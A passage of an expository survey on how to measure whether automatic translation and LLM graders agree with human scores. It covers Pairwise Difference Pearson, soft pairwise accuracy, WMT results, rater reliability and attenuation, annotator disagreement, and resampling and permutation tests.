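Perrella and colleagues deliberately built such graders, which they call sentinels, to find out what a statistic rewards. Each sentinel is a model trained on human scores from earlier WMT rounds, but it receives only the source text, only the reference translation or only the translation being graded. None of the three can check whether a translation is accurate, so a sentinel that ranks high points to a flaw in the test.

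Dilanni and Deutsch compared the sentinels with other graders on the English–German data from 2024. The table shows seven of the 26 graders, with ranks in brackets. Pairwise accuracy here includes ties, with a calibrated threshold. The last column shows a statistic their paper introduces.

| Grader | Pooled Pearson | Pearson within inputs | Pairwise accuracy within inputs | Pairwise Difference Pearson |
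|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9) | 0.381 (4) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
| CometKiwi | 0.229 (16) | 0.244 (17) | 0.467 (12) | 0.288 (11) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.196 (22) | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
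| Sentinel, reference only | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, yet it ranks 13th by pooled Pearson correlation, ahead of CometKiwi, which compares the translation with the source. By the rule above, the sentinel's correlation of 0.262 means that at least 7 percent of the variance in the human scores lies between inputs. The sentinel has presumably learned that long or difficult texts tend to get worse translations. Ordinary trained graders may have learned this too, and their pooled correlations don't show how much of their success comes from it.

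Knowing how difficult an input is can sometimes be useful. A publisher who sends the worst translations to a human editor has to compare translations of different texts, and a text's difficulty helps predict whether its translation needs attention. But it doesn't help in choosing between two translations of the same text.

When only outputs for the same input are compared, the source-only and reference-only sentinels tie for last place, but the translation-only sentinel comes sixth of 26 under pairwise accuracy. Dilanni and Deutsch think that this sentinel mainly detects awkward or ungrammatical writing, and that good graders should easily beat it.

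### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Averaging Pearson's correlation over inputs has its own drawback, because each correlation is computed from a couple of dozen outputs at most and all the correlations count equally. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one with a misplaced comma, the sentence's correlation depends entirely on that comma. It still counts as much as the correlation for a sentence that some systems failed to translate at all.

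Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which Dilanni and Deutsch propose, compares only outputs for the same input but computes one correlation for the whole data set. For each input and each pair of systems, it takes the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the two grader scores. It then correlates the two sets of differences:

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{i<k} (x_{ij}-x_{kj})(z_{ij}-z_{kj})}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_{i<k} (x_{ij}-x_{kj})^2 \ \sum_j \sum_{i<k} (z_{ij}-z_{kj})^2}}$$

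The formula subtracts no averages because each pair enters in both directions, so the differences always average zero. If every system has an output for every input, you can get the same number more simply by subtracting each input's average from all the scores for that input, then computing pooled Pearson on what remains. PDP therefore uses only the first of the two parts of the covariance.

In the three-grader example, people's scores for Q exceed their scores for P by 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs. Grader B's differences are −1, 2, −1 and −1, which gives a PDP of $1/\sqrt{2 \times 7} = 0.27$. Grader C's are 0, 0, 4 and 0, which gives a PDP of 0.71. PDP uses all four inputs, including those that dropped out of the average of separate correlations. If a grader always gives outputs for the same input equal scores, PDP is undefined, and Dilanni and Deutsch set it to 0.

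PDP places the translation-only sentinel 16th, lower than the other three statistics do. It also gives more weight to serious errors. Across the artificial graders described earlier, each of which detects one category of error, PDP has a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the average penalty for an error in that category, compared with 0.30 for pairwise accuracy. But the two statistics correlate about equally with the total points deducted for a category across all systems (0.88 for PDP and 0.90 for pairwise accuracy). The argument for PDP is therefore strongest for people who worry about rare but terrible translations.

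PDP's main weakness is that one extreme pair can dominate the sum. Suppose 100 pairs of translations each differ by one point in both the human and the grader's scores, and the grader gets the direction right in exactly half of them. PDP is then 0. If we add one pair in which a system left the text untranslated, and both people and the grader scored that output 25 points below the other, PDP rises to 625/725, or 0.86, although the grader is still no better than chance on the other 100 pairs.

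Dilanni and Deutsch tested this and other disturbances by adding artificial errors to a copy of the human scores and treating the copy as a grader:

- With a single extreme score, PDP and pooled Pearson fell more than the statistics that treat each input separately.
- With random errors on every score, PDP and pooled Pearson fell least.
- With a bonus for all outputs of one system, they again fell less than the others.
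- With a random amount added to all scores for an input, only pooled Pearson changed.

They consider the first result tolerable because an evaluator can find extreme scores by inspecting the data and can limit their size. They count the second in PDP's favour. But a statistic that barely falls when a grader becomes noisier also makes a noisy grader harder to detect. PDP's insensitivity to favouritism towards one system is acceptable only if the evaluator also compares whole systems.

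### From Spearman to soft pairwise accuracy

WMT has tested graders on whole systems since 2007 and has changed its main statistic three times. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) trace these changes and propose the latest one in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy*.

| Years | Statistic | Reason for adopting it |
|---|---|---|
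| 2007–2013 | Spearman | assumes less about the scores than Pearson |
| 2014–2020 | Pearson | takes account of how far apart two systems are |
| 2021–2023 | Pairwise accuracy | limits the influence of outlying systems and matches the usual task of choosing between two systems |
| from 2024 | Soft pairwise accuracy | takes account of how certain each comparison is |

Pairwise accuracy between systems is the share of system pairs in which the same system has the higher average score from both the grader and the human raters. Averages are rarely tied, so this is almost equivalent to Kendall's $\tau$, which is then twice the accuracy minus 1. WMT dropped Spearman in 2014 because it harshly penalised swapping two nearly equal systems, and adopting pairwise accuracy brought that problem back.

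Pairwise accuracy is also coarse. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so only 92 values are possible, and the accuracies of real graders fall in a small part of that range. On the English–German data from 2022, 21 graders had only 11 distinct accuracies, between 0.626 and 0.813, and five graders had the same one.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) replaces the verdict on each pair of systems with a p-value. To get it, a program takes the two systems' scores on every input, swaps them or leaves them in place at random, and recalculates the difference between the systems' averages. It does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and a value around 0.5 that the scores cannot separate the two. With $p^h_{ik}$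 from the human scores and $p^g_{ik}$ from the grader's,

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ik}-p^g_{ik}\right|\right)$$

The next table shows an invented case with three systems, P, Q and R. People are sure that R is the worst but can hardly tell whether P or Q is better.

| Pair | Human p-value | Grader X | Credit | Grader Y | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
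| P and R | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Q and R | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Average | | | 0.88 | | 0.68 |

Grader Y orders all three pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 1.00, compared with 0.67 for X. SPA ranks X above Y because X's one mistake concerns two systems that people could not reliably separate either, while Y's scores give only weak evidence that R is worse.

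The formula also penalizes a grader for being more certain than people. If a third grader had a p-value of 0.01 for P and Q, it would agree with people that P is better but receive a credit of only 0.71, about as much as X gets for favouring Q. This is reasonable if P and Q are equal, but the human p-value also depends on how many outputs people have scored. A small real difference that is clear in 2,000 human scores may not show in 200, and a precise grader that detects it before the human scores do loses credit.

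Thompson and colleagues compared the two statistics on six data sets from 2022 and 2023. Using SPA, they found 31 percent more statistically significant differences between graders on average. SPA also gave a different value to every grader except two whose scores were identical. On the English–German data from 2022, it separated 163 of 210 pairs of graders, compared with 108 for pairwise accuracy. Its rankings also changed less when the researchers removed some of the systems. These results don't prove that SPA ranks graders more accurately, because nobody knows their true ranking. The two statistics gave similar values to most graders, so SPA's main advantage is that it can distinguish more of them.

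SPA treats a system's score as the average of its scores on single outputs, which is a practical problem for some older graders that score the whole test set at once. BLEU, for example, counts matching word sequences over the whole set before it calculates a score, so SPA evaluates a slightly different version of BLEU from the one people use.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In 2025, WMT used SPA for whole systems and calibrated pairwise accuracy for single translations. When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system results with ordinary pairwise accuracy, only two graders' values changed by more than 0.02. But SPA sorted the graders into 20 significantly different groups, while ordinary pairwise accuracy produced 10.

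For its next round, WMT (2026) announced that it would again rank graders by their correlation with human scores, for both single translations and whole systems. It did not specify the exact statistics. Human raters would see three systems' translations of a text at the same time, which should make scores for the same text easier to compare. WMT also added a task in which graders decide whether a translation is free of errors, and it will evaluate their answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient. The speech translation conference IWSLT also uses SPA for whole systems.

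### Good on systems, poor on single outputs

Many graders do much better at one level than at the other. These are some of the 2025 results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. Graders whose results did not differ significantly can share a rank.

| Grader | Whole systems, SPA | Single translations, pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
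| Claude 4 | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.797 (4) | 0.368 (30) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |

DeepSeek-V3 and YiSi-1 rank systems equally well, but YiSi-1 is far better on single translations. Claude 4 is also clearly better than COMET-22 on systems, but clearly worse on single translations. The ties discussed earlier probably explain part of the difference between the two levels, since they disappear once the scores are averaged.

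Averaging also reduces random error. If one system's outputs are always half a point better than another's, and a grader's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the grader gives the better output the higher score on a single input only 57 percent of the time. Over 400 inputs, the standard deviation of the error in the difference between the two averages falls to 0.14 points, so the better system gets the higher average practically every time.

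A consistent bias towards one system has the opposite effect. Suppose the better system leads by half a point on average, with a standard deviation of three points across inputs, and the grader copies the human scores but adds 0.6 points to every output of the weaker system. The grader then reverses only the pairs in which the better system leads by less than 0.6 points, which is 8 percent of inputs if the differences are normally distributed. It is right on the other 92 percent of single comparisons but ranks the two systems in the wrong order, and testing on more inputs will not correct the ranking.

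Such biases occur in practice. Some developers train their translation systems to score well on a particular grader, which then tends to overrate those systems. Lavie and colleagues repeated the 2025 comparison using only systems that were unlikely to have had such training, mostly general language models and public translation services. The SPA of COMET-22, a likely training target, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the SPA of GPT-4.1 and chrF hardly changed. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any grader used in its training.

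### Systems of similar quality

A grader that correlates highly with human judgment over a wide range of systems may still be unable to tell similar systems apart. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) examined automatic benchmarks that use graders to rank chatbots. AlpacaEval, for example, has a language model compare each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed reference model and reports how often the chatbot wins. The paper took its human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

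They first computed Kendall's $\tau$ over all pairs of chatbots, then over only the pairs whose benchmark scores differed by less than a typical improvement in recent papers. They put that improvement at 0.5 points for MT-Bench and 2 points for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | $\tau$, all pairs | $\tau$, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.869 | 0.196 |
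| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |

Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.869 means that AlpacaEval orders 93 percent of pairs of models as people do. For close pairs, the figure is 60 percent, which is not much better than chance. A gain of one or two points on AlpacaEval is therefore only weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

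Some of the drop is unavoidable. Pairs with nearly equal benchmark scores are by definition the ones the grader separates least clearly, and people find many of them hard to separate too. There are also few such pairs, so the individual values are imprecise. MixEval-Hard, for example, reaches −1.000 for pairs less than 0.3 points apart. But every benchmark in the table shows a large drop, and developers face the same close comparisons when they try to tell whether a small gain is real.

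A fixed reference model contributes to the problem. If the reference is far stronger than two chatbots, it wins every comparison against both, and the benchmark cannot separate them. Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness when people did the judging. They took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked the models using only the votes that involved one chosen reference model. For each of the ten commonest models as the reference, the correlation with the full Arena ranking was below 0.6. (Each of these rankings also rests on fewer votes, which by itself makes it less reliable.)

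A significance test on a grader's scores can rule out chance in the choice of inputs, but it cannot show that people would see the same improvement. In the 2025 WMT results, a gain of 0.87 BLEU points had an 80 percent chance of being statistically significant according to BLEU itself, but it took a gain of 3.0 points for an 80 percent chance that people also found a significant difference. For GPT-4.1, which scored translations from 0 to 100, the corresponding gains were 1.5 and 6.1 points.

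### How the choice of systems favours some graders

The systems in a test also affect which qualities a grader has to measure. Translation researchers distinguish adequacy, how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, from fluency, how natural it sounds. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* split the human penalties in five WMT data sets from 2023 and 2024 into adequacy and fluency penalties. In 26 to 33 percent of system pairs, the system with better adequacy had worse fluency. A grader that gives each system a single score can't agree with both the adequacy ranking and the fluency ranking of such a pair.

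The variance of the systems' average scores was three times as large for adequacy (0.36) as for fluency (0.12), so the overall human ranking mostly follows adequacy. Ranking the systems by adequacy alone agrees with the overall ranking on 96 percent of pairs, while ranking them by fluency alone agrees on 76 percent. This favours graders that concentrate on meaning. The difference in variance arises partly because human raters penalize errors of meaning more heavily, a judgment about quality that graders ought to share. It also arises because the systems in these tests happened to differ more in adequacy, and a different selection of systems could have favoured other graders.

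The paper proposes adding artificial systems with a chosen spread of adequacy and fluency. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that such systems do not resemble real ones, and instead give the real systems unequal weights. They describe the balance of a test by

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. With equal weights, $\beta$ is 0.84 for the English–German data from 2023 and 0.69 for 2024, so a grader of fluency could have moved up the ranking between the two years without any change in the grader.

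The evaluator chooses a target for $\beta$, and an algorithm finds the weights that reach it while staying as close to equal as possible. In the weighted version of SPA, each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. Unequal weights make the test less varied. If four of 12 systems have a weight of 0.2 each and the other eight share the remaining 0.2, the test is only about as varied as one with six equally weighted systems. The weights also cannot reach every target. If no two systems in the test differ more in fluency than in adequacy, no weighting can bring $\beta$ below one half.

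Shayegh and Kazemi leave the target balance to the evaluator, who may have good reason to put meaning first in a medical text. They don't claim that any particular balance is correct. That would require knowing the mix of systems people will want to compare in future, which nobody knows.

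## Disagreement among people and small samples

The earlier sections mostly treated the human score as the truth. In practice, raters misread outputs, interpret instructions differently and sometimes hold different opinions, so even a perfect grader won't always match their scores. Evaluators also often have labels for only a few hundred outputs, which limits how precisely they can measure a grader's performance.

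### The attenuation formula

PRMSE is based on the assumption that each human score is a true score plus a random error. Under this assumption, the reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. The correlation between two people's independent ratings estimates the reliability of a single rating. Reliability also applies to an automatic grader whose scores vary from run to run.

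Random errors do not change the covariance between grader and human scores on average, but they widen the spread of the scores, and Pearson's formula divides by that spread. The observed correlation is therefore

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_g}$$

where $R_h$ and $R_g$ are the reliabilities of the human and grader scores. If $R_h$ is 0.64 and the grader has no random error, a perfect match shows up as a correlation of √0.64 = 0.80. If the grader's own reliability is 0.81, the highest possible value drops to 0.72.

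Averaging several people's ratings raises this ceiling. The average of $k$ independent ratings has a reliability of $kR_1/(1+(k-1)R_1)$, where $R_1$ is the reliability of one rating. If one rating has a reliability of 0.64, the average of three has a reliability of 0.84, which puts the ceiling at 0.92. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same kind of limit from the variance of individual votes, and points out that a grader close to the limit has little room to improve, even if its correlation is well below 1. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling when people disagree more about some items than others.

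The formula also depends on the grader's reliability, which gets less attention. Choi and colleagues estimate a comparable reliability for language-model graders by varying their instructions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, and accept values above 0.7. A grader with a reliability of 0.7 could not correlate above 0.84 even with error-free human scores. Running a grader several times and averaging its scores raises this limit. Averaging does not remove consistent mistakes, however, and a grader that always favours long answers can still have a reliability near 1.

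When several automatic graders are compared with the same human scores, noise in those scores multiplies all their expected Pearson correlations by the same factor, the square root of the human reliability. If that reliability is 0.64, true correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.72 and 0.64. The order stays the same, but the gap is smaller and harder to detect. Dividing an observed correlation by this factor corrects for the noise, much as PRMSE does for squared error.

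Labeling errors can lower F1 far more than a correlation when positives are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe and people mislabel 2 percent of both the safe and the unsafe outputs. They will label about 39 outputs unsafe, and only half of those will be unsafe. Scored against these labels, a grader that is right about all 1,000 outputs has an accuracy of 0.98 but an F1 of only about 0.66.

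### Slips and differences of opinion

The attenuation formula treats all disagreement as random error. This is reasonable when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, but not when raters consistently want different things.

The SummEval data set contains two sets of human ratings for its 1,600 summaries, one from three experts and the other from five crowdworkers. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes rate the summaries. From the smallest model to the largest, which is 64 times the size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero, at 0.04 for the largest model.

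Random error cannot explain the difference. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Correcting for it raises the grader's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, and its correlation with the crowdworkers stays at 0.03. The experts' own ratings predict the crowdworkers' no better than the grader does. (The experts' reliability is probably overstated, because they rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Krippendorff's alpha between them rose from 0.41 to 0.71.)

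The crowdworkers' agreement with one another hardly reflected differences between systems. Which system wrote a summary explains 18 to 34 percent of the variance in the experts' average ratings, but only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The source article explains 11 to 16 percent of the crowdworkers' variance. Narayanan suggests checking how much variance the system explains before using any set of ratings to validate a grader that will rank systems. This check is easy to run, but ratings of equally good systems would also fail it. It is unknown why the experts and crowdworkers differed, since the two groups followed different procedures as well as having different expertise.

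### What votes and averages discard

Most data sets store one label per item, usually a majority vote or an average. Votes of six to four and ten to nothing in favor both become "yes". If four people rate a summary 1, 1, 5 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all four had rated it 3, so the average doesn't show whether they disagreed about the summary or all found it mediocre.

Taking the majority vote discards the minority's ratings, which is harmless and even useful if the disagreement comes from careless mistakes. But suppose three of five raters always prefer short answers and the other two always prefer detailed ones. The majority vote then favors the short answer every time, so a grader that always picks the shorter answer has 100 percent accuracy against it, although the grader disagrees with two of the five raters on every item.

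How researchers combine human ratings can also change which grader looks best. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three language-model graders with expert ratings of summary relevance. On the items where the experts disagreed most, Mistral Large had the highest Spearman correlation with the median expert rating (0.42) and Claude 3 Sonnet the lowest (0.36). When a single expert's rating replaced the median, Sonnet had the highest correlation (0.22, against 0.19 for Mistral). The gaps are small, but a researcher with only one rating per item would have picked a different grader.

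The choice between median and mean also arises for a grader that rates each item many times. On the summaries where all three experts gave the same relevance rating, Sonnet's Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.49 using the median of its 20 ratings and 0.60 using the mean. The experts' median and mean are identical on these summaries, so the entire gain comes from averaging Sonnet's ratings, which preserves small differences that the median removes.

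### Clear and disputed items

A single correlation over all items can hide how well a grader does on the clear ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore split their data by how far people agreed. In one of their data sets, MNLI, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the agreement among individual people, and the agreement between the human majority and the majority of 20 verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet.

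| Human labels | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between majorities | Same majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the grader seems to agree with people as well as they agree with one another. On items where people are unanimous, it falls well short of their level of agreement, and it looks better than people only on items where people disagree with one another. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the impression of human-level grading comes largely from these disputed items.

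That conclusion needs some qualification, because alpha between people is 1.00 on the unanimous items by construction. The researchers selected items on which those five people agreed, and a sixth would sometimes have dissented. The two alpha columns also aren't directly comparable, because a majority's judgment varies less than an individual's. Perhaps the most useful figure is how often the grader disagreed with five unanimous people, since ambiguity is a poor explanation for those errors. The rate was 11 percent of items, and 20 percent in a similar data set called SNLI.

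Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a grader that answers at random. Suppose two people label 100 yes-or-no items and agree on only 30. A coin toss would match each person's labels on about 50 items, so it would appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other. If the two people agreed on 95 items, the coin toss would still match each of them on only about 50, and it would clearly look like a poor grader.

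For subjective ratings, the paper proposes the binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that needs no single correct label. It groups items by their median human rating, compares the distribution of all human ratings in each group with the distribution of the grader's, and averages the differences. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical. Plots of these distributions showed that Mistral, which had an alpha of 0.49 for coherence, never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although more than 24 percent of summaries had a median human rating of 5.

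A grader can match the distribution of human ratings without matching people's judgments of individual items, as the paper acknowledges. If people rate one summary 2, 3 and 3 and another 3, 3 and 4, both have a median of 3 and fall in the same group. A grader that swaps the two sets of ratings still has a divergence of 0. The paper therefore recommends also reporting correlations separately for items on which people agree.

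### Items with more than one defensible rating

A single rater can also find two answers defensible. Whether a sarcastic remark is toxic may depend on who is speaking, and the instructions may not specify which reading to use. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most annotation tasks force the rater to choose one answer, so people and language models may choose differently even when they accept the same set of answers.

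Suppose raters must call a remark either toxic or harmless, and 40 percent choose "toxic". If none of the others would also accept "toxic", 40 percent of raters find that label defensible. If half of the others would accept it, the share is 70 percent. A filter that removes remarks when at least half of raters find "toxic" defensible should keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced choices are the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot determine which sets of answers raters would accept, unless the instructions settle every case where a rater would accept more than one answer, for instance with a "maybe" option.

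*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes that raters mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of choosing just one. For each answer, the evaluator compares the share of people who accept it with the share of the grader's runs that accept it, then averages the squared differences. The paper also tests how well different agreement statistics work for choosing a grader to filter outputs or estimate how many outputs have some property. Across 11 tasks and nine commercial models, graders chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen by the new method.

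In an earlier version of the study, which tested eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice on a toxicity task, but its filtering decisions matched people's 30 percent less well than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh under forced choice. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distributions of answers. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error. On SNLI, however, the grader with the best Cohen's kappa was also the best at the estimation task.

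These results depend on an assumption about which answers human raters would accept. The data sets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues varied the chance that a rater who chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one, using the range they had measured in language models. When that chance was below about 20 to 30 percent, Kullback–Leibler divergence did nearly as well as the new method, while statistics that reduce the human answers to a single label did worse even when the chance was low. The experiments show how large the problem could be, but they don't measure its size among actual raters.

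They recommend either writing instructions that resolve ambiguous cases or collecting all acceptable answers. If forced choices already exist, about 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough in their experiments to recover most of the benefit. They also object to the Jensen–Shannon measure in *Beyond correlation* because it too relies on forced choices.

### Comparing a grader with human raters

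An evaluator can test whether a grader agrees with people as well as another person would, rather than aiming for a fixed correlation. *Judge's Verdict* applied this idea to 54 language models. Three experts and each model scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with reference answers. A model first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 models passed. The researchers then computed each model's average kappa with the three experts and converted it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the human average.

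The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. Of the 36 models, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and passed as "human-like". Another four, which the paper calls "super-consistent", were more than one standard deviation above it, and the other nine failed.

The correlation test did not change the outcome, because all 18 models that failed it also had a kappa more than two standard deviations below the human average. The z-scores are hard to reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, below the stated human average, but a z-score of +0.61. The paper attributes this to a human average that changes with the model under test, but its formula uses only the three pairs of experts. In any case, a standard deviation calculated from three pairs is an unreliable basis for a pass mark.

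*Judge's Verdict* leaves open whether super-consistent models are more reliable than people or merely ignore nuances. The attenuation formula suggests that a grader can agree with individual people more than they agree with one another simply because it makes fewer random errors. For example, if single ratings have a reliability of 0.64, two people's ratings correlate at 0.64, but a grader that matches the true scores exactly correlates with each person at 0.80. The same reasoning applies roughly to kappa. Agreement between two people is therefore a useful reference point, but not an upper limit on a grader's agreement with people.

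*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, using a modest number of labelled examples. In trials of six models on ten data sets, some models passed on some tasks, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

That test was designed for data in which the same annotators label every item, but large projects often divide the items among annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks a fixed number of human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's label. The model passes if agreement within these mixed panels is at most a set margin below agreement within all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough, and language models passed in about half of the real settings tested.

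Such a test is weak if the people hardly agree with each other. If three raters have an average kappa of 0.80 and a random labeller replaces one of them, the average drops to 0.27, because the random labeller's kappa with each of the others is about 0. If the original average is only 0.10, it drops to 0.03. That loss is less than 0.07, so the random labeller would pass a test that allows a fixed drop of 0.10.

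### When human annotations compete with graders

Another way to use people as a benchmark is to rank a second set of human scores alongside the graders. When Dilanni and Deutsch did this, two further rounds of human annotation ranked first and second under Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) but fifth and eighth under pairwise accuracy with ties.

An invented example suggests why. Two annotators score five translations of a sentence, one of which the system left untranslated.

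| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | −25 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second annotator | −25 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The two annotators agree about the serious error but disagree about every minor one. PDP is 0.996, but pairwise accuracy is only 0.60 because four of the ten pairs are in opposite orders. Calibrating the tie threshold doesn't help. If annotators generally agree on serious errors and differ on minor ones, such as commas, human scores will do well on PDP but not on pairwise accuracy. This fits the noise experiments described earlier, in which random errors lowered PDP less than pairwise accuracy.

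Dilanni and Deutsch take the higher human rank as evidence for PDP, assuming that people judge translations better than programs do. That assumption may be right, but a good statistic could still rank a consistent program above a single annotator, even if the average of many annotators is better than both. Because a second human annotation also contains random errors, with a reliability of 0.64 it correlates with the first at only 0.64. A noiseless grader with a true correlation of 0.85 would correlate at 0.85 × √0.64 = 0.68. The result is therefore good evidence that PDP is less sensitive to disagreement over small errors, but weaker evidence that it ranks the automatic graders correctly.

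### Confidence intervals by resampling

Even with perfect human labels, an agreement statistic would change if the evaluator had happened to pick other inputs. The bootstrap estimates this variation from the data at hand:

1. Draw inputs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Some inputs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every score that belongs to each drawn input.
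3. Compute the agreement statistic on this new data set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95 percent of the values is the confidence interval.

In the three-grader example, Grader B's pass-fail accuracy is 0.75, and its bootstrap interval runs from 0.375 to 1.00. Grader C has no errors, so every resample gives 1.00 and the interval has zero width. The bootstrap is known to fail this way in tiny samples. An exact calculation for eight correct verdicts out of eight gives an interval with a lower end of 0.63.

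The second step matters because verdicts on the same input are rarely independent. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a grader that misreads an answer may get several of its criteria wrong at once, so resampling single verdicts makes the interval too narrow. Suppose a grader judges 50 answers on ten criteria each and gets 85 percent of the 500 verdicts right. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. If errors on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large and the margin grows to about ±6 points.

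Resampling only the inputs measures how the result would vary with new inputs and the same systems. Estimating how a grader would do on new systems requires resampling the systems too, and there are usually few of them. With 16 systems, as in SummEval, a whole-system Pearson correlation of 0.70 has an approximate 95 percent interval from 0.31 to 0.89. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) also found wide intervals when they applied resampling to graders of summaries.

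Small samples can make a conflict between statistics look more meaningful than it is. In 38 comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Elangovan and colleagues examined, people preferred GPT-4 53 percent of the time. As graders, GPT-4 chose GPT-4 74 percent of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet chose it 45 percent of the time. Sonnet's rate was closer to the human rate, but GPT-4 had the higher alpha with the human majority (0.27 against 0.20). With 38 comparisons, a share near one half has a standard error of about 8 points, so neither result is a firm basis for choosing a grader.

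An interval from resampling inputs also doesn't account for how other raters would have judged. Narayanan resampled whole articles 2,000 times and found that the grader's correlation for coherence was 0.54 higher with experts (0.57) than with crowdworkers (0.03), with an interval from 0.47 to 0.60 for the difference. More articles would narrow that interval, but the correlation would still depend heavily on which panel rated them.

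### Testing the difference between two graders

Two graders' confidence intervals can overlap even when one grader is clearly better, because both score the same inputs and are compared with the same human labels. A permutation test takes this pairing into account. If the graders were equally good, it would not matter which one had produced which scores. As in soft pairwise accuracy, a program randomly decides whether to swap two scores on each input, but here the scores are the two graders'. It then recomputes the difference between their agreement statistics, and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is again the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. For correlations, the evaluator first has to put both graders' scores on a common scale so that the swaps don't mix, say, scores out of 1 with scores out of 100.

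Graders B and C from the example differ in their pass-fail verdicts on only two items, and C is right on both. Randomly swapping their verdicts on each of these items gives four equally likely outcomes, two of which have a gap as large as the real one in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.5, so the eight items give practically no evidence that C is better, even though its accuracy is 1.00 and B's is 0.75. Even if C were right every time, the two graders would have to disagree on at least six items for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

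With more data, the pairing becomes useful. Suppose two graders judge the same 500 outputs with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.82. Their intervals, each about ±3 points, overlap. But if exactly one grader is right on 25 outputs, and the more accurate grader is right on 20 of those, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.004.

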